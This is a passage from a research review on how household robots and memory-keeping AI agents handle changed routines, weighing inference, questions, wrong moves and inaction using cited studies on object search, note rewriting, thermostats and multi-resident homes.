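Wang and Srivastava simulated homes in which nobody tells the robot when the residents' routine changes. The homes have two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and 76 to 104 objects. For 13 days everyone follows a normal routine. On days 14 to 23 one resident is ill and stays at home, so a glass that usually stands in the kitchen is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand. Life then returns to normal, and in the longer runs the same resident is ill again on days 32 to 41.

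The robot has to answer questions about where an object is. It picks a room, sees every object and resident there, and may try two more rooms if the object isn't there. This gives it clues to the illness, because it can see that someone who normally works in the office is in the bedroom.

The researchers compared five kinds of memory. The simplest, called last-seen, uses no language model. It lists the rooms where the robot has seen each object and searches them in order, most recent first. In two others, a language model writes notes about the home every night and chooses rooms from those notes alone. One of these, the claim store, attaches a condition to each note, such as a time of day. The other, the playbook, also merges notes. In the last two, the model can read the object's 40 most recent sightings, with or without notes of its own.

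| Memory | First room right | Found within three rooms | Drop on first day of first illness | Drop on first day of second illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-seen rule | 82.1% | 95.0% | 59 points | 31 points |
| Sightings only | 85.2% | 95.9% | 47 points | 25 points |
| Sightings and notes | 85.6% | 96.6% | 57 points | 29 points |
| Notes only (claim store) | 77.0% | 86.9% | 51 points | 48 points |
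| Notes only (playbook) | 76.0% | 85.3% | 66 points | 63 points |

The accuracy figures come from ten homes over 31 days, with one illness. The drops come from three homes over 50 days and cover only the 14 objects that changed rooms because of the illness. Each drop is the fall in first-room accuracy from its average over the previous four days.

The last-seen rule beat both notes-only memories in every home. Part of its lead came from updating its list after every room it opened. When it updated the list only at night, as the notes-only memories did, its first guesses were no better than the claim store's. Letting the language model read the sightings closed the gap, and having it write notes as well brought no measurable improvement.

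None of the memories performed well on the first day of the first illness. In the ten-home run, accuracy on the objects that moved fell to about a third. It fell again on day 24, when the resident got better and the robot kept looking in the sickroom.

The three methods that kept sightings dropped only about half as far in the second illness as in the first. To find out why, the researchers reran them with every sighting from days 14 to 23 deleted. Last-seen's second drop grew back to 61 points, so its improvement had depended on sightings from the first illness. The two language-model methods lost part of their improvement.

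Last-seen did better the second time because the bedroom was still on its list. It would have looked there even if the resident had swapped bedrooms for good, so the improvement doesn't show that it can recognize an illness. This approach works for searching, because a robot that can check three rooms can allow for several arrangements at once, but a robot putting away a clean mug has to choose one place.

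### What the notes left out

Any understanding of the illness should have appeared in the notes. A week after the resident recovered, the three note-writing memories held 426 notes that put an object where it had gone during the illness, and none of them mentioned that anyone had been ill. Of these notes, 238 gave a time of day as the condition, 133 used "always", 12 mentioned a person being at home, and 43 gave some other condition. One note recorded the resident's glass moving to the bedroom and back, but a later version left out the bedroom.

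In eight further runs, Wang and Srivastava gave the model the information it had lacked. On night 13 they told it that a resident was ill and staying at home, and asked what would change. Its predictions were good. The next day, the answers to 47 of 59 questions about that resident's objects were in a room the model had named. But in seven of the eight runs the model later dropped the illness from its notes, and in three of those it did so within three nights.

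In the run with the best predictions, all 11 answers were in rooms the model had named. The model also observed the resident in the office once that day, and its evening update marked the illness as "not supported". The same update recorded that his glass stood on the nightstand during the day, as if the glass were normally kept there.

So the model had accurate information about how an illness affects a household, but it didn't keep the effects linked to their cause. This is a problem whether the robot infers the reason for a change or asks the owner. An owner can explain that the mugs are on the shelf because of her shoulder, and a week later the robot may remember only that they are on the shelf.

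The evidence has clear limits. The robot's perception was perfect, there was only one kind of change, and the second illness affected the same resident as the first. All the notes came from one language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its extended reasoning turned off. The results for the second illness come from three homes, with 4 to 11 questions in each on the first day of that illness. The robot only searched and never tidied or asked, so it couldn't annoy anyone and nobody corrected it.

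A more basic limit is that every change in these homes is temporary. No household permanently moves its glasses to the bedroom, for example. The study can therefore test whether a robot remembers an arrangement that comes back, but not whether it can tell which new arrangements will last.

### Why rewritten notes get worse

Notes can deteriorate even when nothing in the world changes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without notes. They had the model write down lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only a little over half of the same puzzles when it used its notes. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Since the solutions were correct, the repeated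 rewriting must have made the notes worse.

In a longer test, a model scored 43.2 percent when it rewrote its notes in place, 64.0 percent when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 76.6 percent when it had only the raw records of past attempts. The same problem appeared in more capable models. When GPT-5.5 had full control of its memory, its score rose from 78 percent to 80, then fell to 68.

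According to Zhang and colleagues, one cause is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. "Mugs on the shelf while the shoulder is bad" becomes "mugs on the shelf". Their tasks were puzzles, web shopping and simulated chores in worlds that stayed the same, so the figures may not apply to a home, where old records can also mislead after a lasting change.

Still, the result counts against overwriting old notes, as Liang and colleagues' agent does. Overwriting is right if the household has moved its mugs for good, but if the owner's shoulder heals, the agent has no record that the mugs used to be kept in the cupboard.

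A robot that keeps dated records of where it saw things doesn't have to decide what to forget on the first morning after a change, though it still has to decide where to put the clean mugs. These records took up less than 75 KB a day in the homes in Wang and Srivastava's study.

### Learning a new routine overnight

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, tested a robot on a lasting change. The robot helps one person at a desk by fetching things and putting them away. Its memory divides the person's routine into phases, such as preparing food, eating and working. Each phase has its own rules, such as bringing the milk when the person pours cereal. Every evening a model uses the day's video to revise the memory, which then stays fixed until the next evening.

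The researchers let the robot learn a cereal breakfast for five days, then switched to a different routine with vitamins, water and a can of Coke. They scored its choices against video of the person, labelled frame by frame with the help the robot should give. On the first day of the new routine, the robot did worse with its old memory than the same model did with no memory. After one evening of revising its memory, it had caught up with a robot that had learned only the new routine. A robot whose memory the researchers froze kept doing worse than the model with no memory. When the routine changed from vitamins to cereal instead, the robot didn't catch up until the third day.

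The robot revised its memory in one evening, after seeing a single day of vitamins. An owner who had really changed her breakfast would be pleased with such a quick response. But if she had only run out of cereal, the robot would probably have made much the same revision and brought her vitamins the next morning. The experiment includes no such one-off days. It doesn't test a return to an earlier routine either, because the robot that switches to cereal has only ever learned the vitamin routine.

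Neither Wang and Srivastava's homes nor Lee and colleagues' desk requires a robot to tell a lasting change from a passing one. The homes always return to an earlier arrangement, so a robot could do well there by remembering every place it has seen an object. The user at the desk never goes back to an old arrangement, so a robot could do well by assuming that yesterday's still holds. Lee and colleagues also note that their robot sometimes acts when the user has only picked something up for a moment. They say asking would often be better in such cases, but their system has no way to do so.

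### Letting the owner's words decide

An owner can often make clear whether a change is meant to last with a word such as "today" or "always". *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that relies on such cues. The system keeps one record of what each user wants, which it builds from conversation, and another of where things are. The model that plans the robot's tasks has instructions to save lasting preferences and to leave temporary requests in the current conversation. Afterwards, a second process reads the dialogue and applies the same test.

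The robot updates its record of where things are when it looks. If it finds an object missing from the place recorded for it, the robot has to correct the record, and the program rejects any new plan that leaves the correction out.

In a test with a real robot arm, a user stated a dietary preference, later changed it, and then asked for a sandwich. The robot chose 20 of 24 steps correctly after the change, and 24 of 24 when preferences had stayed the same. In simulation, the researchers moved objects without updating the robot's record of where they were. The robot corrected the record in 76 of 88 trials when the researchers asked for the object by name, and in 77 of 88 when they used a photograph. These scores don't measure how often the system mistakes a temporary request for a lasting preference.

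CarryOn records where things are separately from where the owner wants them, so the robot doesn't assume that a stray mug is where she wants it. If it found the four mugs on the shelf, it would record their location but still believe that she wants them in the cupboard. If she had changed her arrangements without saying so, CarryOn would have nothing new to add to its record of preferences. The robot would have to ask, and relying only on questions worked badly after a switch in Liang and colleagues' home tests. The disagreement between the two records does give the robot a reason for doubt, but Wang and colleagues don't test whether it could prompt a question.

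### Objects that wander

Some objects move so often that a new position is only weak evidence of a lasting change. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people where they keep 15 everyday things and how fixed each place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Respondents rated the places for toothbrushes as very fixed, for mugs as moderately fixed, and for chargers as loose.

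The researchers wanted to know when a robot should personalize its search. They defined personalizing as using the owner's personality, measured with a short questionnaire, not habits the robot had observed. They trained a model on simulated households based on the survey. For the loosest objects, knowing the owner's personality raised the share of first guesses that named the right room from 47.8 to 61.0 percent. For the most fixed objects, it made no real difference (78.4 percent without it and 78.0 with it).

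In a blind comparison, however, the participants preferred the general predictions to the personalized ones. Excluding ties, they chose the personalized predictions 36 percent of the time for loose objects and 28 percent for fixed ones.

The study doesn't cover changes in a person's habits, but its ratings could help a robot decide how much to read into a single sighting. In the earlier calculation, mugs strayed onto the shelf on 20 percent of mornings, and one sighting raised the probability of a lasting change from 0.1 to 0.33. For an object that strays on only 2 percent of mornings, one sighting would raise it to 0.83. For an object that strays on 60 percent of mornings, the probability would reach only 0.14. (If fixed objects also change their usual place less often, the robot should start below 0.1 for them, which would bring the 0.83 down.)

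Objects of the same kind also differ in how often they move. In *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026), a robot learns this for each object. It keeps two counts per object, a and b, and estimates the probability that the object will stay where it is for another day as a / (a + b). Each day the object stays adds 1 to a, and each disappearance adds at most 1 to b, depending on how sure the robot is that the object has gone. The starting values come from objects that look similar. With the study's settings, a mug that starts with a 61 percent chance of staying put would reach about 80 percent after a month in one spot. If the robot finds the mug in a new place, it keeps using the same counts for it.

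In simulated homes, this method was better than earlier methods at predicting which objects would still be in place at the next visit. Giving the program each object's true rate of movement didn't improve its overall score, because chance largely determines which object moves next.

Both methods can help a robot distinguish a real change from the everyday movement of objects, but neither can determine whether a toothbrush that has spent three days in the guest room is there for a week or for good.

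### What real homes have recorded

The formula at the start of this section needs real values for π and S(n), but very little data from real homes shows how often objects move permanently. Canh and colleagues say the available real-world datasets lack reliable timestamps and histories long enough to study how individual objects behave over time.

Canh and colleagues tested their method on 3RScan, a collection of repeated 3D scans that *RIO* (2019) introduced. It contains 1,482 scans of around 450 real indoor environments, according to *Beyond Controlled Environments* (2020), or about three scans each. Even some of the most frequently scanned environments have only 5 to 12. In the 47 environments used for the test, only 23 objects disappeared. The researchers had to treat the scans as if they were a day apart, and learning about individual objects made no measurable difference. With so few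 scans of each place, nobody could tell whether a chair that had moved would stay in its new position.

Privacy is one reason data from real homes is scarce. *Break Out the Silverware* (2025) explains that photographs of homes often contain personal details that are hard to remove. Its real-home test set has 100 pairs of a kitchen photograph and a household item, each labelled with where the item is kept. The labels show where people store things but not when those places change. Li and colleagues call long-term tracking inside homes invasive and hard to scale.

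Researchers have mostly invented households instead. Patel and Chernova needed weeks of object movements for *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022), but they found that datasets with object locations covered only a few hours and longer ones didn't include locations, so they generated five fictional households. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023) added more day-to-day variation, and researchers still use the resulting dataset, HOMER+.

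In *O-STaR*, Menon, Schmiede and colleagues used generated households to test a robot whose beliefs about where objects are fade over time. Between searches, the robot shifts a little of its confidence from the places it favours to all the others. When the researchers corrupted 30 percent of its starting beliefs, it found 72.7 percent of objects, compared with 48.7 percent for a robot whose beliefs didn't fade. This is good evidence that a robot should let old beliefs weaken, but it doesn't show how often real households change their arrangements or how long the changes last, because the program that generates the households sets both. The earlier assumption that a household changes each convention about once a year is also a guess.

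### The missing observation

Researchers could settle the question with dated records of object positions from a few dozen real homes over a year or more. They would also need to ask the residents about each change, perhaps a month later, and whether they had meant it to last. The records would have to include lasting changes, one-off exceptions and routines that lapse and return.

They could then show a robot only the first morning of each change, then the first three days, then the first week, and have it predict which changes would last. A fair test would compare its predictions with those of the formula based on duration alone, using π and S(n) measured in other homes. A robot that clearly beat the formula on the first morning, because it had noticed the suitcase or the resident in bed, could safely infer a good deal. If it did no better than the formula, it would have to ask, or wait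 for as long as passing changes usually last in that kind of home.

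## What do questions, wrong moves and inaction cost the owner?

Asking, waiting and guessing wrong all have drawbacks for the owner. People can agree on how unsure the robot is about the mugs and still want it to do different things, because some mind its mistakes more than others. The robot should ask freely if a question takes a few seconds and bothers nobody, but infer what it can if questions are a nuisance. Leaving things alone works well only where a job left undone does little harm, and acting first works well only where the owner can easily undo a wrong move.

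Suppose the probability p that someone put the mugs on the shelf on purpose is 0.3. The earlier rule for when to ask then gives these expected losses under three sets of invented penalties.

| Price of an unwanted reversal | Price of clutter left out | Price of a question | Return the mugs | Leave them | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | Leave |
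| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 3.0 | Return |

The first row has the values used so far. The second might suit an owner who works from home and hates interruptions, and the third might suit a household with a toddler who pulls down anything within reach. The robot's belief about the mugs is the same in every row.

### A simulated home that counts interruptions

*DomusMind* (Xu, Wan and Xue, 2026) presents a simulated smart home in which an agent must weigh interruptions against mistakes. Each step represents an hour. When conditions are right, the simulator suggests one action, such as turning on a light when somebody moves, cooling a hot room or unlocking the door for a delivery. The agent can carry out the action, ask the resident first, delay, or do nothing.

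The simulated resident has two hidden traits, tolerance for automation and sensitivity about privacy. These traits and the type of action determine the probability that she approves, and the simulator draws her yes or no at random using that probability. In the runs with preference drift, she abruptly becomes less tolerant of automation and more sensitive about privacy, and later both traits return to their original levels. In other runs, the devices become slower and fail more often, or both kinds of drift happen together.

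The researchers compared four main agents. One followed a fixed rule and ignored the resident's traits. Another learned her traits once and then froze its model. A third kept updating its model and had an uncertainty gate. The last, called the oracle, could see her true traits at every step. The table gives the results under preference drift, with one standard deviation across runs after each ± sign.

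| Agent | Success | Share of suggestions it asked about | Safety violations per 100 sensitive suggestions | Total cost, on the benchmark's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.45 ± 0.02 | 25% | 0.0 | 13.1 ± 0.9 |
| Personalised once | 0.42 ± 0.10 | 19% | 10.6 ± 14.5 | 43.4 ± 41.9 |
| Kept updating, asked when unsure | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 76% | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 19.8 ± 3.0 |
| Oracle | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 44% | 14.5 ± 3.3 | 54.0 ± 9.4 |

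A safety violation is a sensitive action, such as unlocking the door, that the agent took although the resident would have refused. The agent using the fixed rule committed none, presumably because it always asked about sensitive actions. For the agent personalised once, the spread in violations is larger than the average, so some runs must have had far more violations than others.

Recovery times varied even more. The updating agent took an average of 83 steps (give or take 91) to get back to 90 percent of its earlier success, and the fixed rule took 144 (give or take 117). These ranges overlap too much to tell which recovers faster.

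Xu and colleagues also varied the threshold at which the updating agent asks. As it asked more often, its success generally rose and its safety violations fell to nearly zero. They plot the trade-off between success and annoyance so that a designer can choose a point residents will tolerate.

### Why asking raises the score

Much of the curve follows from how the benchmark defines success, so it is weaker evidence for asking than it looks. A step succeeds if the agent doesn't act and the resident would have refused, or if the agent acts, the resident would have approved and the device works. When the agent asks, it learns her answer and obeys it, so the step can fail only if the device fails.

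Let a be the share of suggestions that the resident would approve and e the share of attempts on which the device works. An agent that always acts succeeds on a·e of the steps, and one that never acts succeeds on 1 − a. An agent that always asks succeeds in both kinds of case, for a total of a·e + (1 − a). With a at 0.5 and e at 0.9, the three scores are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.95. The asking agent scores 0.95 without knowing anything about the resident, and the score includes no penalty for interrupting her every time.

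This also helps explain the oracle's score of 0.53. If it knows that the resident has, say, a 60 percent chance of approving, but not what she will say this time, it will be wrong 40 percent of the time when it acts. Xu and colleagues give the same explanation and also cite device failures. The oracle also asked much less than the updating agent. In the runs where only the devices changed, it never asked, and its success fell to 0.43. So its low score isn't evidence that knowing someone's preferences is of little use.

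In those same runs, where the resident's preferences didn't change, the updating agent asked about 79 percent of suggestions, slightly more than the 76 percent it asked about when her preferences did change. At this setting it seems to ask about most suggestions either way, which is safe but doesn't help anyone who wants a robot that asks only when something has changed.

The last column of the table is more useful because it takes interruptions into account. It adds up penalties for questions, delays, safety violations, attempted actions, retries and waiting time. The fixed rule had the lowest total of the four, under preference drift and in both of the other settings. The updating agent succeeded more often but asked three times as many questions.

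Xu and colleagues chose the penalties themselves, and their list has gaps. It has no separate penalty for unwanted actions that aren't safety-critical, so switching off a lamp that someone is reading by is penalized no more than switching off one that nobody needs. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and not a calibrated copy of a real home, which seems right. It can be used to find the best policy for a given set of penalties, but the penalties have to come from people.

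### What a question costs

Hu and colleagues measured how their 18 participants felt about the timing of questions. Each person tidied three boxes of five objects. In one round the robot asked questions during the work, in another it asked them afterwards, and in a third it asked nothing and left the participant to decide what to tell it.

Participants rated overall workload at about 3.1 on a seven-point scale in all three rounds. They rated interruption at 3.20 when the robot asked questions during the task, 2.28 when it asked afterwards and 2.52 when it didn't ask. The difference across all three rounds could be due to chance, though the difference between asking during the task and asking afterwards just reached significance. Even so, 11 of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred no questions.

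When the robot saved its questions for the end, participants felt more need to reconstruct what they had been doing (5.33, against 3.56 when it asked during the task). One person walked back to the table to look at an object before answering. So a robot that waits until dinner to ask about the mugs interrupts less, but by then the owner may have forgotten why she put them there.

These figures come from a laboratory study in which people aged 19 to 33 spent about an hour handling objects that weren't theirs. The robot could ask at most three questions about each object. Some participants found even that a lot, and one wanted a way to pause the questions when busy.

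*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) measured the burden of questions more directly, for a robot arm that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The online study included 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with mobility limitations, and three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. A "robot" asked participants a question every minute or two while they did sums, transcribed a video or did nothing else. Some questions were multiple choice. For others, they had to draw a box around a piece of food or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up.

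After each question, participants rated how demanding it had been, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. The average was 0.36 for people without limitations and 0.40 for the other group. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation, which was nearly 0.3 in both groups. How demanding a question is apparently depends much more on the person and the moment than on their group.

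The researchers then built a robot that asks only when its uncertainty about how to pick up the food outweighs the predicted burden of asking. In a feeding study with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, it succeeded 26 percent more often than a robot that never asked. It also added 47 percent less to people's workload than one that always asked.

In their simulations, the selective robot averaged 0.67 for success when it used burdens learned from people without limitations, compared with 0.29 for a robot that never asked and 0.73 for one that always did. When it used burdens learned from the group with limitations, it asked less and scored 0.34. A robot that asks people less because questions tire them may serve those people worst.

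Simulated people are a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) describes an attempt to use simulated residents to repeat a one-week field study of when a smart speaker may start a conversation at home. The simulated residents' willingness to talk didn't match that of the real ones, and the difference was clear for activities such as sleeping, resting and doing chores.

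People usually tell researchers that they want a robot to do routine jobs by itself and check about unfamiliar ones. Several participants in *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) said this, and one worried about a robot moving things that were still in use. The rule is sensible on most days, but it can fail after an unannounced change. If the owner now keeps the mugs somewhere else, the robot may still treat putting them in the cupboard as routine and do it without checking.

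A question also leaves people feeling in charge. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people rated how much control they would feel with each of four household robots described to them. In the study's statistical model, compared with a robot that the user steers by hand, one that acts autonomously on what its user has taught it lowers that feeling by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. An autonomous robot that follows the manufacturer's program lowers it by about 1.9 points, and a robot steered by a remote operator lowers it by about 2.0. Participants wanted more control in riskier situations, such as making a snack for a child with allergies.

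That result favors robots that learn a household's own conventions, as long as those conventions still hold. The survey doesn't cover robots that follow a lesson their owner no longer agrees with. Its participants were also mostly young women at or near a university, judging robots they had never used.

### Living with a thermostat that never asked

The Nest thermostat went on sale in late 2011 and learned a heating and cooling schedule from people's adjustments, without asking what they meant by them. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed one. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. The evidence is old, and nearly all the people in charge of the thermostats were men who liked new technology. But the participants were living with the device in their own homes, some for nine months.

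One man turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and his Nest thermostat learned the lower setting as a new routine. He had been pleased with the Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it and said he felt he had "lost control over it". A three-week study that began in February would have missed this change. Another participant called the thermostat "arrogant" for overriding the temperature set for that evening.

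Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours. Eight said it learned badly. Most people liked the device overall, mainly because it was easy to control from a phone. Few were willing to give up the learning features, and people worked around them instead. One man erased the schedule and then adjusted the temperature no more than three times a day so that the thermostat wouldn't learn anything silly. After he deleted the temporary changes it had saved, it stopped learning, and he assumed this was his fault.

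The Nest also had a feature that saved energy when it detected nobody at home. It once switched on while a man was working in the house, and the temperature rose to about 80°F. He turned the feature off, then walked past the thermostat every hour for six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. In four of the ten diary households, the feature wasted energy because it failed to detect that everyone had left. One of the 19 households gave up on the Nest.

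So an agent that never asks can still take up a lot of its owner's time. These owners checked schedules, deleted entries and changed their behaviour to suit the device, and none of that would appear in a count of wrong temperatures. Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag an exception, such as an adjustment made for a guest, so that the device ignores it. They add that people may not know at the time that something is an exception, and the same is true when an owner moves mugs.

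### What a wrong move costs

The best recent experiment on robots that move things measures people's confidence in the robot, not their inconvenience. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before and after watching, each participant bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the participant's stated confidence in it into a score from −5 to 5.

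| What the robot did | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle and pushed it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 |

Smoothly doing the wrong thing hurt the robot's reputation less than clumsiness did. Of those who saw the thermos go into the trash, 42 percent thought the robot had succeeded. When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, people didn't lose confidence in it. The evidence that the type of failure matters is fairly weak, because the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold after correction for multiple tests, and each average has a standard error of more than 0.8.

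In a home, the order of harm would be nearly the reverse. An owner can forgive a robot that fumbles a bottle, but she would want her thermos back. The viewers didn't own any of these objects, and they were betting on whether the robot would do its job next time, so their scores don't measure how much it harms an owner when a robot undoes a change she wanted. The scores do suggest that a robot which puts four mugs neatly back in the wrong place will look competent, and that some people won't notice anything wrong, which is a problem if the robot relies on them to correct it.

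People standing beside a robot do tend to react to its errors. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examined robot errors outside the laboratory and found that people responded to 98 percent of them and volunteered information about what had gone wrong for 58 percent. The percentages suggest a small sample, perhaps 43 errors. If an owner had the same 58 percent chance of correcting each mistake with the mugs, the robot would learn of a change after fewer than two mistakes on average.

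But people seem to lose interest after repeated errors. In the same study, successive errors led participants to look at their phones, walk away or otherwise disengage in 46 percent of interactions, and to speak more negatively in 54 percent. People who corrected a laundry-sorting "robot" in *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) usually reacted most strongly to its first error and less to its last.

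Suppose an owner has a 60 percent chance of speaking up after the first mistake, and that chance halves each time she lets a mistake pass. Then about one time in five she never says anything, and the robot keeps using the cupboard indefinitely. A robot could guard against this by asking sooner once it has made a mistake. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) recommends something similar for construction-style tasks, because people became less willing to rely on a robot after as few as two errors.

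None of these experiments involved a robot tidying away something its owner had deliberately put out at home. There may be few chances to study this yet. According to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), relatively few robots that handle objects have been used repeatedly in people's homes.

### When help doesn't come

Four mugs left on a shelf matter little to most owners, but people who depend on help can lose much more when an agent holds back. Freedman, Margolis and colleagues (2026), in *The Future Availability of Family Caregivers*, write that about a third of older Americans with care needs suffer some bad consequence because they don't get enough help. In 2022, 15.1 percent of everyone aged 65 or over in the population they studied had such a consequence. The survey they used asks about 12 of these consequences, listed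 in *Associations between Caregiver-Provider Communication Quality and Unmet Care Needs Among Older Adults*, including going without a hot meal or clean clothes, having to stay in bed, and making a mistake with medicines. Other studies link unmet needs to emergency visits, hospital stays and death.

Younger disabled people are more likely to have unmet care needs. Parikh, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Unmet Service Needs and Associated Person‐Reported Outcomes*, analysed surveys of 61,829 Americans who receive publicly funded long-term care, a third of them under 65. Overall, 29 percent said that the services didn't fully meet their needs, including about 35 percent of those under 55 and 23 percent of those aged 85 or over. Of the people with unmet needs, 41 percent liked how they spent their days, compared with 70 percent of the rest. Thirty-four percent were as active in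 their community as they wanted to be, compared with 57 percent of the rest.

These surveys can't prove that missing help caused the unhappiness, although the gap remained after the researchers allowed for health, disability and living arrangements. They also measure the lack of human care, and no one has measured what happens when a robot that could help waits for an answer instead. Hesitating over a mug is less serious than leaving someone without a meal, but if the robot finds the pill box in a new place and won't touch it until somebody replies, the resident may miss a dose.

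A person's dependence on a robot is not enough reason for it to act more boldly. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four older adults and showed them videos of a cabinet that opens its own drawers and a cart that carries things. The older adults wanted the system to check with them before it closed a drawer or moved, partly so that it wouldn't startle or hurt them. They also wanted the cart to come unasked when their hands were full, and reminders when their medicine was due. Some already forgot where they kept things and opened drawer after drawer to find them. If a robot moves such a person's belongings, she may spend a long time looking for them.

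Constant questions wear people out too. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) tested a four-legged assistance robot in its operator's home and found that giving the robot more autonomy eased the operator's mental load. Questions, wrong moves and undone jobs may all be a greater burden for a resident with a bad shoulder or a failing memory than for other people. If all three burdens increased equally, the robot's best choice would stay the same. Its choice depends on which burden increases most, and that probably differs between someone who can't reach the cupboard and someone who can't remember what is in it.

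### Measured prices and guesses

The best data are on questions. Researchers have measured how demanding people find them and how much they interrupt, but only over an hour or two, not over months at home. For wrong moves, researchers have measured lost confidence and how often bystanders speak up, but not how an unwanted reversal affects the owner. For inaction, surveys show how serious a lack of care can be, but nobody has worked out how much of that harm a cautious robot would add or prevent.

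The penalties used for the mugs are therefore guesses, as are those in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. The rule for when to ask depends only on the ratios between the penalties, but to estimate those ratios, researchers would need the same people to rate questions, wrong moves and inaction on one scale. None of these studies did that.

The missing ratios affect ordinary decisions. If the owner would mind a reversal no more than clutter, which is rated 2, the lowest p at which the robot should ask rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The robot that estimated p at 0.09 from past mornings should then clear the shelf without asking.

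## Who made the change, and whose wishes count?

These calculations all treat the household as one person. But in many homes, two or more people want the mugs in different places, which creates a problem for each of the four views. If the robot tries to infer what four mugs on the shelf mean, it needs to know who put them there. If it asks, it needs to know whom to ask. If it leaves the mugs alone, it sides with whoever moved them last. If it acts and waits for correction, one resident may correct it for doing what another wanted.

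If the robot knows who moved the mugs, it may not need to ask about them. Suppose an adult who leaves mugs on the shelf does so deliberately nine times in ten, and a toddler one time in fifty. If the robot thinks the adult and the toddler are equally likely to have left them there, p is 0.46, and under the earlier rule it should ask. If it knows the toddler did it, p is 0.02 and it can tidy up; if it knows the adult did, p is 0.90 and it should leave the mugs there. The method for inferring wishes from the state of a home assumes that one person, Alice, arranged everything. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals, but leave that to future work.

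### Two residents and one shelf

Suppose Nora moves the mugs to the shelf every morning because she likes them by the coffee machine. Sam, who taught the robot to use the cupboard, puts them back every evening. Neither has changed their mind in months, but a robot that stores only one location for mugs will register a new arrangement twice a day.

If the robot rewrites the entry at each sighting, the entry flips twice a day too. This still happens if the robot discounts old sightings. Once the sightings have alternated for a while, the most recent place has 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight, which is 53 percent when γ is 0.9 and 59 percent when it is 0.7. That share is more than half for any γ below 1, so the entry changes at every sighting. The guarantee of at most one mistake per switch doesn't help either, because the robot unloads the dishwasher only 365 times a year and two switches a day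 allow 730 mistakes.

The robot can instead store "Nora: shelf" and "Sam: cupboard". Both entries stay true, so it has nothing to relearn. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory with software agents that work for several people. Each user stated document preferences, such as filename and date format, only in the first round. An agent with one memory for all users kept 11 percent of these preferences in later rounds, no more than an agent with no memory. Letting the shared memory include private material raised that only to 15 percent. The paper's own system, which files each note under the users and agents it applies to, kept about 90 percent.

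But each of those users got a separate document, whereas Nora and Sam share a kitchen. From separate notes, the robot could learn what each of them wants but not where to put the mugs. It could obey whoever is giving the instructions. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) includes a test setting in which an agent treats the current user's preferences as authoritative and other people's as hints. A robot that did this would put the mugs on the shelf when Nora tells it to unload the dishwasher and in the cupboard when Sam does, so the mugs would keep moving.

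Recording the disagreement itself changes more. If the entry reads "mugs: Nora wants the shelf, Sam wants the cupboard, not settled", the robot no longer takes mugs in either place for a new convention or for clutter. It can leave them where it finds them and raise the matter once, when both people are in the room. Until they decide, it could put Nora's own mugs on the shelf and Sam's in the cupboard, if it can tell them apart. (That may be hard. Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues (2025), in *PersONAL*, found robots well behind people at finding objects from a description of who owns what.)

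### Who gets to decide

Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied how people interact in smart homes with several users. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, distinguished "pilot" users, who set up the devices, from "passenger" users, who live with the result and usually have less control. That gap hasn't closed; a participant in *Control in Context* (2026) said his wife couldn't change routines he added in one particular app. Some people want to limit others' control. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), one person asked for a way to lock settings so a sister couldn't change them.

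Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Taiwanese families at home for *You Can't Just Automate It*, which contains the closest case to Nora and Sam's argument. One husband capped the water heater at 42°C because he thought hotter water was wasteful. In winter his wife raised it to 50, and when he found his shower too hot he turned it back down. She sometimes discovered this after she had undressed. Eventually she gave in and got used to adjusting the temperature herself before each shower. An assistant that learned from the heater's settings would probably take 42 as the family's preference and 50 as a brief exception, though the couple still disagree.

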